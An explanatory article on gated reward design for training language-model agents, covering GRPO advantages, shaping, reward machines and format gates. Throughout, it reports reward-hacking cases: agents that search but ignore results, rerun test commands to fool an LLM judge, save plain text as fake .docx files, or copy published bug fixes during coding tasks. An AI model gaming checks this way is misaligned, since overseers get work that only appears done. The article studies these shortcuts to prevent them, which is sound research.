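# Gated rewards in reinforcement learning for language-model agents: making the answer reward depend on required steps

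## Rewards, shortcuts and the idea of a gate

In reinforcement learning, a program scores an AI system's attempts at a task, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A gated reward is a score in which one part counts only if the same attempt also passes another check. Much recent work on gates concerns agents, which are language models that act over several turns and call tools, such as a search engine or a code shell, before they answer. Agents often learn to score well without doing the work their designers intended, and gates are one way to try to prevent this.

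### One question from start to finish

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to answer questions with the help of a search engine. One question asks for the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born. They prompt the model to reason first, and again whenever it receives new information, and then to either search or answer.

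The trained agent first writes that it needs to find out where the singer comes from. It then writes a query, "Curious fragrance information", between two markers that identify it as a search. When a program detects the closing marker, it pauses the model, runs the query against a copy of Wikipedia and pastes the best-matching passages into the text. One passage names Britney Spears. The agent writes more reasoning, searches for Spears's birthplace and finds McComb, Mississippi. This is enough to answer the question, but the agent sends a third query about where McComb is, which Jin and colleagues interpret as the agent checking itself. It then writes its answer between another pair of markers.

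The full text, from prompt to final answer, is called a rollout, or trajectory. A rollout also ends if the agent has taken the maximum number of actions, which is four in these experiments. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses almost the same prompt and again allows four turns.

Another small program extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer. "McComb, Mississippi" matches exactly and earns 1, while anything else earns 0. This reward for a correct final result is called the answer reward; for a coding agent, the equivalent would be a reward for passing a set of tests. Jin and colleagues used no other reward, so the model earned nothing for tidy formatting or for searching. They also trained a comparison model without a search engine, which named Beyoncé as the singer, answered "Houston" and got 0.

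### Why designers pay for process

A single reward of 1 or 0 at the end gives little information about which steps led to it, so the agent has to find out by trial. In a typical set-up, the training program samples several rollouts for the same question, scores them, and adjusts the model to make the text it wrote in the better rollouts more probable and the text in the worse ones less probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for search agents, compares rollouts in this way. The adjustment treats each rollout as a whole. If the agent answered correctly after two useful searches and a pointless one, all three become more likely, and if it answered correctly without searching, not searching becomes more likely.

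This works as long as some rollouts succeed. On a hard question that takes many searches, every attempt may fail and score 0, which leaves no better rollout to learn from. Researchers call such a reward sparse. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, give sparsity as the reason for adding process rewards, which score how the agent worked (searching, citing, making valid tool calls) separately from whether the result is right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives the same reason for a recent wave of methods that assign credit to individual search steps.

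Process rewards vary considerably in how closely they track useful work. *MemRetriever* (2026), which trains an agent to search a long-term memory, rewards each search according to how much of the needed evidence it newly finds, so the designers must know in advance which evidence is needed. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on agents that write research reports, includes a much simpler term that counts the agent's valid tool calls, divides by six and caps the result at 1. A separate format term gives 0.5 for a properly marked final report, 0.2 for citations, 0.2 for written reasoning and 0.1 for at least one valid tool call. Both terms let the agent earn reward before it can write a good report, but neither depends on whether the report is right.

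### Three ways to score without doing the work

A shortcut is behaviour that earns reward while skipping the work the reward was meant to encourage. The simplest shortcut is guessing. "Houston" was a guess that failed, but a model that happened to remember Spears and McComb would have earned the full reward of 1 without searching. Guesses succeed often enough to be worth making. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a model with 7 billion parameters answered about 41% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA from memory. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, describes two search agents with the same accuracy. One searches and answers from what it finds, while the other ignores the search tool. Both earn the same answer reward, although Verma expects only the agent that searches to cope with facts it never memorised.

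An agent can also guess some steps and look up others. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that agents may follow a few links of a long question and ignore its other constraints, or reach the right answer through a lucky hallucination. An agent that assumed the singer was Spears and looked up only the birthplace would be guessing in this way.

Whether answering from memory counts as cheating depends on whether the designer wants the answer or the evidence for it. For example, IKEA, a method in Lin and colleagues' survey, gives a higher reward for a correct answer when the agent used fewer searches to reach it.

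An agent can also take a different kind of shortcut, earning the process reward without solving the task. Six well-formed queries on the wrong subject, followed by a tidy report with citations, would earn full marks under the two *DEEPRUBRIC* terms above. The best-known example predates language-model agents and comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, timing its movement to their reappearance. It scored 20 percent more than human players on average, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going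 the wrong way.

DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward meant to make the real objective easier to learn, and notes that this shaping reward changed which strategy was best. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw the general lesson that every term a designer adds to a reward gives the model one more thing to exploit.

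Language-model agents do milder versions of the same thing. *MEM1* (2025), an agent that answers several questions in one run, searched less for a while during training, probably because each search was another chance to break the required format. Its reward rose while its answers still lacked substance. Later in training, it searched enough and kept the format valid.

The remaining shortcut, empty compliance, appears once a designer starts checking for the required steps. The agent passes the check without doing the work that the check stands for. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) study a form they call tool-call hacking, in which the agent makes its searches, formats them correctly and may even answer correctly, but its reasoning does not depend on the results. This shows when a meaningful change to the retrieved passages leaves the answer unchanged. On the Curious question,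 an agent that had memorised Spears's birthplace could send one query, ignore the results, answer "McComb, Mississippi" and still pass a check that the rollout contains a search.

Ma and colleagues consider retrieval especially vulnerable to this because reading a page, unlike running code, has no directly observable effects. Command-line work also seems vulnerable. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), part of the reward depends on a language model's judgment of whether the agent followed rules of good practice, such as repeatedly trying to fix a problem and retrying. An agent can mislead that judge by running the same test command several times.

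### What a gate changes

The usual way to combine rewards is to add them up. With *a* for the answer reward and *p* for the process reward, an additive reward is

R = a + w × p

where *w* sets how much process counts. Each term pays out whatever happens to the other, and Verma regards that independence as the hole through which agents escape. Changing *w* makes the hole larger or smaller but leaves it there. A gate multiplies instead:

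R = g × r

Here *r* is the reward term being gated, and *g* is 1 if the rollout meets the condition and 0 otherwise. The total reward may also include ungated terms. Some designers let *g* take values between 0 and 1. Verma's gate, for example, increases smoothly as the answer gets closer to correct.

With a structure gate, a rollout receives the answer reward only if it meets structural prerequisites, which are checkable properties of its form such as a valid format, a completed search or steps in the required order. With an outcome gate, a rollout receives process rewards only if its final result reaches a set standard, usually a correct answer. A staged reward changes which terms are active, or how much they weigh, as training proceeds, so the reward depends on training progress as well as the rollout.

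An invented example shows how much the direction matters. Suppose the process reward is 1 for any rollout with a completed search, *w* is 0.5, and the structure gate also requires a completed search. The structure gate then gives g × a + 0.5 × p, and the outcome gate gives a + g × 0.5 × p. Four possible rollouts on the Curious question would earn the following rewards.

| What the agent does | Additive | Structure gate | Outcome gate |
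|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, reads, answers "McComb, Mississippi" | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Answers "McComb, Mississippi" from memory, no search | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Searches, answers "Houston" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Searches, ignores the results, answers "McComb, Mississippi" from memory | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The structure gate removes the reward for the agent that guessed, but the agent that completed the required steps and answered wrongly keeps its half point. The outcome gate removes that half point but leaves the guesser's reward unchanged. The agent that searched but ignored the results gets the full reward under every rule, because neither condition depends on whether it used what it found.

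In the boat race, a rule that rewarded the agent for hitting targets only if the boat finished would have given it a reason to cross the line. But the rule would not have stopped the agent from circling in the lagoon first.

### What should depend on what

Researchers disagree about whether the gate should require evidence or a correct answer. Ma and colleagues cut the reward for a well-supported answer to 0 if the agent used no tool or never made a valid citation. They also shift the weight from support towards correctness as the agent's accuracy improves. Zhang and colleagues give extra credit for cited, connected evidence only to rollouts that got the answer right, because they think finding the right answer should remain the main objective. Jin and colleagues used no gate and rewarded only exact matches, yet their agent still searched more as training went on. Anyone who proposes a gate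 therefore has to explain what it adds to an exact-match reward.

How well conditioning works is also unsettled. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a model to judge long-form work with the help of tools, and rewards tool use only when the final judgment is correct. Without that condition, the model searched too much, and with the outcome reward alone, it put too little effort into searching. Even with the condition, *OpenReward* does not claim to have eliminated reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed reward.

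The gate pass rate is the share of rollouts that meet the gate's condition. When it is low, the gated reward becomes sparse, which is the problem process rewards were supposed to relieve. A high pass rate makes training easier but doesn't show that the agent uses what it finds, since an agent that searches and ignores the results will also pass every time.

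## How a gate changes what training reinforces

Whether training reinforces a rollout depends on how its reward compares with the others in its group, and a gate works by changing these comparisons. For example, a reward of 1 makes a rollout more likely if the other attempts at the same question earned 0, and less likely if they earned 1.5.

### From rewards to advantages

GRPO turns the comparison within a group into a number for each rollout, called the advantage. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that introduced GRPO, gives the formula in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

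advantage = (r − m) / s

Here *r* is the rollout's reward, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of the text the model wrote in a rollout if the advantage is positive, meaning the rollout scored above the mean, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A larger advantage, in either direction, changes the probability more, although the full method also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities and penalises drift from a reference model.

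Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that every token (a word or part of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the good steps in a failed rollout become less likely too. If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the group produces no update.

The formula also makes the absolute size of a reward irrelevant. Adding the same amount to every reward in a group raises the mean by that amount, and multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the standard deviation by 10. If the answer reward is the only reward, giving 10 points for a correct answer has the same effect as giving 1.

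### Four rollouts under different rules

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the Curious question. In rollout A it searches and answers correctly, in B it guesses correctly, in C it searches and answers wrongly, and in D it guesses wrongly. A correct answer is worth 1 and a completed search is worth 0.5. To keep the comparison simple, the structure gate here gives the answer reward only if the agent has searched, and gives no reward for the search itself. The table shows each reward, with the advantage in brackets.

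| Rollout | Answer reward only | Additive | Structure gate | Outcome gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: searches, right | 1 (+1.00) | 1.5 (+1.34) | 1 (+1.73) | 1.5 (+1.35) |
| B: guesses, right | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.45) | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+0.58) |
| C: searches, wrong | 0 (−1.00) | 0.5 (−0.45) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.96) |
| D: guesses, wrong | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.34) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.96) |

*OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact values depend on how a program computes the standard deviation. The figures here come from dividing the sum of squared deviations by four, the number of rollouts. Dividing by three instead would shrink every advantage by about 13% but would not change their signs or order.

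Only the structure gate makes the lucky guess less likely. The additive reward gives B less than A, but B still scores above the mean, so training reinforces guessing whenever it works. The outcome gate reinforces the guess more strongly than the additive reward does, because it removes the half point that C earned for searching, which lowers the group mean and leaves B further above it.

Only the additive reward gives rollout C credit for searching. C's advantage is still negative, so training makes C less likely, though it discourages the failed guess more. Under either gate, an unsuccessful search gets no more reward than an unsuccessful guess. This could matter early in training, when an agent that has just started to search may often search badly.

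Adding the advantages of the two rollouts that contain a search gives a rough measure of how strongly each reward reinforces searching. The total is 0 with the answer reward alone, about 0.4 with the outcome gate, 0.9 with the additive reward and 1.2 with the structure gate. So in this group the structure gate reinforces searching most, even though it gives no reward for a search alone.

If the ungated half point for searching from the earlier example is restored, the rewards under the structure gate are 1.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, and the advantages are +1.63, −0.82, 0 and −0.82. Training still makes the lucky guess less likely, and it neither reinforces nor discourages the failed search.

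Dividing by the standard deviation also increases the advantages on questions that nearly every rollout gets right or nearly every rollout gets wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If exactly one rollout in a group of *n* succeeds, its advantage is √(n − 1), which is 1.73 for a group of four and 3.87 for a group of sixteen. A strict gate makes success rarer, so the few rollouts that pass it early in training have a large effect on the model, including any that passed by empty compliance.

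All of these rules gate the reward, so training still reinforces or discourages the rollout as a whole. *TACO* (Feng, Wu et al., 2026) instead gates the advantage, separately for different parts of a rollout. Its agent answers questions about images by writing code that crops or enlarges them. During training, the model must answer just before it uses the tool and again afterwards. If the first answer was already right, the tool call and the text after it get no credit for the final answer. If both answers were wrong, the tool call and the text after it are not penalized for the final answer, to encourage the agent to keep trying tools on hard questions. On the Curious question, this rule would give no answer credit to a search that changed nothing, and would not penalize the search in C.

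### What weights can and cannot do

Increasing the additive reward's weight on searching can make training discourage lucky guesses, but only by making it reinforce failed searches. A weighted sum adds the same amount for a search whether the answer is right or wrong, so the rewards of A and D always add up to the same total as those of B and C. In this group, B and C therefore always lie equally far from the mean on opposite sides. With a weight below 1 on searching, the lucky guess is above the mean and the failed search below it. With a weight of 2, the guess gets −0.45 and the failed search +0.45, so training would reinforce a wrong answer because the agent had searched first.

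The structure gate makes both less likely, which no weight can do. Under the gate, a search adds 1 to the reward if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong.

Small weights can also have large effects. Suppose all four answers are wrong but two of the rollouts contain a search. Under the additive reward, the two that searched get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whether a search is worth 0.5 or 0.01 (ignoring the tiny constant that many programs add to the denominator). Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect in *Tev*, their method for training agents on long computing tasks, which adds a score for partial progress to the reward for finishing. When every rollout in a group fails, the weight cancels and the progress score is the entire objective. They consider this safe only because their score compares the agent's files with a known correct solution, which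 a search bonus does not do.

An outcome gate prevents this because all four rollouts would earn 0. A version of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation limits it, because a small weight then stays small.

The nominal weights are misleading in mixed groups too. According to *MO-GRPO* (2025), GRPO's advantages are biased towards whichever reward varies most. For example, if one of sixteen rollouts on a hard question is right and eight contain a search, the answer reward has a standard deviation of 0.24 and the search reward, at half the weight, has one of 0.25. Searching then counts slightly more than answering on this question, although the designer meant it to count half as much.

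Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) directly compared reward weights with a gate in *GDPO*. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on maths problems, with one reward for correct answers and another, much easier to earn, for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses to problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, ran over the limit. The rate clearly rose only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

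Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only for correct answers, which is an outcome gate. With ordinary GRPO, overlong responses on AIME rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, and accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%. The gate shifted the priority away from length more strongly than the weights had. But accuracy fell by about one percentage point on three of the four other benchmarks, and gains were more consistent only when they also normalised each reward separately. A gate can therefore stop an easy reward from dominating without making the hard reward much easier to learn.

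A designer who only needs the answer or the process to take priority can set the weight on the process reward and does not need a gate. If the process reward lies between 0 and 1 and its weight is below 1, every correct answer outranks every wrong one. If the weight is above 1, every rollout that earns the full process reward outranks every rollout that earns none of it. Hu and colleagues use a weight of 0.25, so a rollout that finishes the task earns 1.25 and one that fails earns at most 0.25.

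A large weight on the search reward can lead to the same result as a structure gate if searching is easy to learn and does not make the answers worse. Once the agent searches in every rollout, the search reward is the same for all of them and cancels out of the advantages. The advantages then depend only on the answer, as they do under a structure gate that every rollout passes. Before then, the two methods differ because the large weight reinforces rollouts that search but answer wrongly.

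Even when a reward ranks individual rollouts correctly, an agent that finishes fewer tasks can earn more on average. Suppose one agent finishes 10% of its tasks and almost finishes the rest, while another finishes 25% and makes no progress on the others. With Hu and colleagues' weight, the first agent earns an average reward of about 0.35 and the second 0.31. They calculate that this can happen only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

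### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Earlier research on reinforcement learning looked for bonuses that speed up learning without changing the best policy (rule for choosing actions). *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the central result. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides with the same title, uses a cyclist on a short road to show how a bonus can change the best policy. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. To help the cyclist learn, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so each round trip gives a net reward of 1. The cyclist can therefore get more total reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

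This happened in practice. Klassen quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around the starting point.

The remedy is to give each situation *s* a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close the agent is to the goal. The bonus for moving from *s* to a new situation *s′* is

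F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. Yang and colleagues note that nearly all training of language models sets γ to 1, so that the bonus is simply the change in potential. On the cyclist's road, a move forward then earns an extra 3 and a move back loses 3, so a round trip gains nothing.

This bonus doesn't change the best policy because it lowers the long-run value of every action available in *s* by the same amount, Φ(s). Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other kind of added bonus may make a worse policy optimal. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that for several learning algorithms the bonus has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is.

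For tasks that end, the potential must also be 0 in every final situation, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. When γ is 1, the bonuses along a rollout add up to the final potential minus the starting potential, because the potentials in between cancel. If the final potential is 0, the total is the same for every rollout from the same prompt.

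In GRPO, if a program adds the safe kind of bonus into a single reward per rollout, subtracting the group mean removes it completely, so it has no effect unless the training method gives separate credit to each turn. Hu and colleagues keep the final potential in their reward, and accept that this changes the objective, because without it all the failed rollouts in a group would again earn the same reward.

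An ordinary search bonus changes the objective in the same way. If the potential is 0 before the first search and 0.5 after it, the safe version adds 0.5 when the agent searches and subtracts it at the end, while under the additive reward the agent keeps it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that giving a milestone bonus only once prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which rollouts are preferable.

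Gates change the best policy too, and designers use them for that reason. Compared with the answer reward alone, the structure gate lowers the reward for the lucky guess by 1 and leaves the other three rollouts unchanged. The outcome gate adds 0.5 to the reward for the rollout that searched and answered correctly. Neither change is the same for every rollout, so neither is potential-based shaping. With the answer reward alone, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the agent guessed or searched, but with either gate it earns more if the agent searched.

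A gate can also give a less accurate agent a higher average reward. Under the structure gate, an agent that never searches and answers 90% of questions correctly from memory averages 0, while an agent that always searches and answers 20% correctly averages 0.2. The outcome gate is milder but can still reverse the ranking. Under it, an agent that always searches and is right half the time averages 0.75, while one that never searches and is right 70% of the time averages 0.7.

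### Making reward depend on order

A rule such as "search before answering" depends on what happened earlier, so the scoring program needs a record of the steps so far. Ng, Harada and Russell faced this problem in a grid where an agent has to collect numbered flags in order, so they included the flags already collected in the description of the agent's situation.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, turned this idea into a general tool. A reward machine is a small automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them when certain events occur. Its definition specifies the states, the starting state, any final states, and the rules for choosing the next state and the reward. A separate labelling function detects the events.

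In one example, an agent must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine starts in a state that means "no coffee yet" and moves to another state when the agent picks up coffee. Reaching the office gives a reward of 1 in the second state and 0 in the first. Stepping on a decoration ends the attempt with no reward.

The same device can express all the rules for the Curious question. Only the rewards differ:

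| Current state | Event | Next state | Additive | Structure gate | Outcome gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search yet | Search returns results | Searched | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| No search yet | Correct answer | End | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No search yet | Wrong answer | End | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Searched | Correct answer | End | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Searched | Wrong answer | End | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that answers first cannot earn the reward by searching afterwards, because the state machine is already in its "End" state. A designer can require a further step, such as opening a page after finding it, by adding another state between "Searched" and "End".

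Reward machines can recognise any order of events that a regular expression can describe, including loops and alternatives, but they cannot keep an unlimited count. They can keep a capped one. For example, a reward for up to six tool calls needs seven states. The labelling function is a more practical limit. If it detects only that a search returned results, an agent can meet the requirement without using them.

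Toro Icarte and colleagues designed their reward machines partly to help the agent learn, since an agent in the office cannot always tell from its location whether it has already fetched the coffee. A language model usually needs this help less, because its state, as Yang and colleagues define it, is the prompt plus everything written so far, which includes the record of earlier searches. For a language model, the machine is mainly useful for calculating the reward.

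For some tasks, a program can check prerequisites without knowing the order in which the agent worked. In one of Hu and colleagues' tasks, the agent builds a database from messy sales data, and the links between tables depend on the tables themselves being right. Each part's score is capped at the lowest score among everything it depends on. If the links are perfect but one of the tables scores 0.4, the links earn 0.4 of their credit. Two rollouts that end with the same files get the same reward, because the files are enough to check whether the tables are right. But "McComb, Mississippi" is the same answer whether the agent searched for it or guessed, so a gate on searching has to check the rollout's history.

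The designer also has to decide exactly where a gate opens. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each reward a priority and a threshold, and counts a lower-priority reward only if the higher-priority one clears its threshold. Its coding agent gets −2 if it submits nothing, −1 if it submits no changes, 0 if its changes fail the tests and 10 if they pass. The threshold is 0, and the paper's formula closes the gate at exactly 0, so a failed attempt earns no process reward. The paper's description of the method, however, closes the gate only when the changes are missing or empty. Training gives credit to a well-conducted attempt that fails, such as rollout C, only if the gate is open at exactly 0.

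## The case for paying for answers only when required steps are present

A structure gate withholds reward from correct answers that lack the required steps. Its supporters justify this by arguing that the answer reward alone reinforces whichever route succeeds most often, and early in training that may well be the shortest one.

Suppose an untrained agent gets 40% of questions right by guessing but only 30% by searching, because it searches badly. The answer reward then favours guessing, even if the agent could get 70% right by learning to search well. As it searches less, it produces fewer search rollouts to learn from, so it may never get near 70%. Under a structure gate, guessing gets no reward and searching gets an average reward of 0.3, so the agent keeps searching and has a chance to improve.

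This argument holds only if the required steps eventually lead to better answers or are useful in themselves, as citations are to a reader who wants to check a report. Training must also be unlikely to produce those steps without the gated reward, which experiments would have to test.

### What happens when a shorter format also pays

In *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested which response format models adopt when they can choose. They trained six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on maths, coding and logic problems. Under a strict rule, a response earned the format reward only if it contained written reasoning followed by an answer. Under a flexible rule, a response could also earn the reward by alternating between reasoning and answers, or by giving an answer with no reasoning.

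The researchers had expected the models to reason at length on hard problems and skip the reasoning on easy ones. Instead, the models in every flexible run ended up answering without any written reasoning.

This usually made them less accurate. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, Gemma-3 12B scored 94.6% after strict training and 86.4% after flexible training, and Qwen-2.5 7B scored 92.4% and 85.5%. Strict training won 21 of the 24 comparisons across four sets of problems. The exceptions were Gemma-3 4B on GSM8K, Qwen-2.5 7B on the coding problems and Ministral 8B on planning puzzles, each by less than one percentage point. (The paper's text nevertheless has strict training ahead on GSM8K for every model.)

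The models do not seem to have dropped their reasoning because it earned less reward. Under the flexible rule, both formats received the same 3 points. A correct answer added 3 points and a wrong one subtracted 5, so each mistake lowered the reward by 8 points. If the accuracy gap for Gemma-3 12B was similar during training, giving up the reasoning lowered its reward by about 0.66 points per question. This is better evidence for the gate than if the models had simply maximised their reward, because it suggests that a model can adopt an approach because it is easy to learn, even when another would earn more.

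Sanyal and colleagues then looked at the order in which models learn. They rewarded three formats, each of which contained the one before:

- a final answer in a box;
- a boxed answer inside a marked answer section;
- written reasoning followed by that answer section.

Each format earned the same amount, and a response that met the hardest requirement collected all three rewards. The models still learned the box first, usually within 200 to 300 training steps, and then the answer section. The paper is inconsistent about the hardest format. According to the introduction, the models never learned it, but the results section describes its reward rising last, once the models were well on their way to mastering the second format.

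The abstract and the results sections also conflict over larger rewards. The abstract says the collapse to the simple format persists even with a fourfold weight. In the results, when the hardest format earned four times the reward of the easiest, the models again began with the easiest, but after 150 to 200 training steps they improved on the other two together. These results support the more modest conclusion that models learn the easy parts of a reward first, and that a large enough reward can get them to learn the hard parts later.

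In another test, each response could match only one of three formats, and every run settled on the easiest. This is less surprising, since all three earned the same format reward.

None of these experiments includes a gate. Sanyal and colleagues added the format reward to the correctness reward, so a correct answer in the wrong format still earned the correctness reward. Even so, the strict rule preserved the reasoning. The experiments are good evidence that a reward should not accept answers that skip steps the designer wants, but they don't show that a gate enforces this better than a large weight does.

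Another possible remedy is a stronger penalty on drift from a reference model. The model found the answer-only shortcut under a weak penalty but not under one three times as strong. However, the stronger penalty also left the model with a lower reward, and a penalty on all change applies to improvements as well as shortcuts.

### Gates on format

The simplest gate in use multiplies the answer score by a format check. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, train search agents with the reward

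R = F1 × format

where *format* is 1 if the rollout has the required structure and 0 otherwise. F1 measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer. On the Curious question, "McComb" alone would score 0.67, because it contains one of the two words in "McComb, Mississippi" and nothing else. The same answer in a broken format would earn 0. Wu and colleagues took this design from two earlier search agents, R1-Searcher and ZeroSearch.

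The required structure puts reasoning, search queries and the final answer between separate markers. It does not require a search, since the agent is supposed to search only when it needs outside information, so an agent that reasons briefly and then answers from memory passes the gate. A gate like this ensures that a program can find and score the answer, but it does not discourage guessing.

Logic-RL, a 2025 method for training models on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, gives 1 point for a valid format and takes away 1 for an invalid one. It checks the answer only if the format is valid, adding 2 points if the answer matches the solution and subtracting 1.5 if it doesn't. A correct solution in an invalid format therefore loses a point. Graph-R1, an agent from the same year that queries a graph of linked facts, scores format separately and adds the answer score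 only when the format score is at its maximum.

Separate format credit matters because it distinguishes a well-formatted rollout with a wrong answer from a page of gibberish. A pure product gives both 0, while Logic-RL and Graph-R1 give the well-formatted one a higher reward.

Wu and colleagues show why a designer might want that difference. When they trained search agents with ordinary GRPO, the agents' writing broke down, first into a mixture of letters and symbols and then into endless repetition. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed at step 58 of 205, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed at step 40. They link the collapse to unbalanced updates, which kept pushing the model away from well-written rollouts with wrong answers while there were too few successes to pull it back towards coherent language.

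They fixed this by rebalancing the advantages rather than changing the gate. Their experiments show that a format gate is not enough to keep an agent's output readable, but they didn't test whether separate format credit would have helped.

### A gate on the finished file

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to office work, where agents have to produce spreadsheets, Word documents and structured reports. A larger language model simulates the user and scores each result against a list of criteria.

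An agent can exploit this arrangement by writing plain text and saving it with the ending ".docx". The result isn't a Word document, and a real user could not open it as one. But a judge that scores only the text may still give partial credit. Tan and colleagues therefore run a fixed program before the judge:

R = valid file × judge's score

If a required file is missing or malformed, the agent gets 0, however good the text is.

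A small Gemma model was trained on the office tasks with and without this check. The training reward rose steadily with the check, and the randomness of the agent's choices stayed stable. Without it, the reward collapsed after step 40 and the choices became much more random.

The result is striking, but it comes from one model on one set of tasks, and it doesn't quite fit the explanation. If the agent had learned to get credit for fake files, its training reward should have risen or at least held steady, because the judge was rewarding them. Instead, reward fell and randomness rose suddenly, which looks more like the breakdown that Wu and colleagues describe. The fake files may have caused that breakdown by making the reward noisy, but Tan and colleagues plot reward and randomness, not the share of fake files. The comparison does show that the check made this training run stable.

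They present the check as following recent practice in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the Chinese electronics company's family of models. For office-style tasks, Xiaomi breaks the evaluation into yes-or-no items. Code checks whatever it can settle definitively, such as file formats and database values, and language models judge the rest. If the item scores are simply added together, a format item is weaker than a gate, because a fake file loses credit only for that item.

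### Withholding reward for a forbidden route

Xiaomi does withhold the whole reward in another situation, perhaps the clearest example of why it matters how an agent reaches its answer. In one common kind of coding task, an agent receives an old version of a program and a description of a bug, and it earns the reward if its repair passes a set of tests. Since the bugs come from real projects, somebody has usually published the repair already.

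The agents looked for existing fixes. One had to fix a bug in pytest, a testing tool, and installed a newer release to read the corrected code. Another downloaded the latest version of Matplotlib, a plotting library, and a third read the change history of the relevant bug report. The tests don't distinguish a copied fix from one the agent worked out, so both receive the answer reward.

During training, a grading agent examines the attempts at each task together. If it confirms that one of them cheated, Xiaomi sets that attempt's reward to 0 and recalculates the group's advantages. If another attempt repaired the bug honestly, the copied repair's reward is now below the group mean, like the lucky guess's reward under the structure gate. Training then discourages copying and reinforces the honest repair more strongly.

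This gate requires that a step be absent, which is harder to check than whether one is present. A program can detect a search by looking for one marker, but a grader can rule out cheating only by considering everything the agent did, including tricks nobody has seen before.

Xiaomi therefore combines the gate with other defences. It removes later versions from each project's history, deletes leftover files that could reveal the solution, and blocks network access. It also has a separate agent attack each environment, fixes the weaknesses it finds, and repeats this until the attacks fail. Because these defences are used together, even a very low rate of cheating would not show how much withholding the reward contributes.

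### Chains and graphs of prerequisites

The gates described so far each have a single condition. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of gates to score individual tool calls. A correct call needs the right tool, the right argument names (keys) and the right value for each argument.

Suppose the correct call asks a weather tool about the city "Paris" and the day "Friday", but the agent sends the same city and day to a news tool. A reward that adds 0.4 for the tool, 0.3 for the keys and 0.3 for the values would give this useless call 0.6. MATCH makes each part depend on the part before it:

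score = n × (0.4 + 0.3 × k + 0.3 × k × v)

Here *n*, *k* and *v* are each 1 if the tool name, the keys and the values, respectively, match the reference call, and 0 otherwise. The call to the news tool now earns 0. The right tool with the wrong keys earns 0.4, the right tool and keys with a wrong value earn 0.7, and a perfect call earns 1. The gate removes credit for arguments that are meaningless without the right tool, but still gives partial credit when the tool is right and the arguments are wrong. As in Graph-R1, a small format reward does not depend on the gate.

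Liu and colleagues compared this with an additive reward from an earlier method, ToolRL, and with a binary reward for a completely correct call. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each reward and tested it on two sets of tool-use problems, API-Bank and BFCL. Some runs also used a curriculum, which selects training examples near the limit of the model's current ability. The table gives overall accuracy in percent.

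| Reward | API-Bank, with curriculum | API-Bank, all examples | BFCL, with curriculum | BFCL, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 72.19 | 66.67 | 62.87 | 59.62 |
| Additive | 65.33 | 64.32 | 60.05 | 57.73 |
| Binary | 64.82 | 60.47 | 57.38 | 53.91 |

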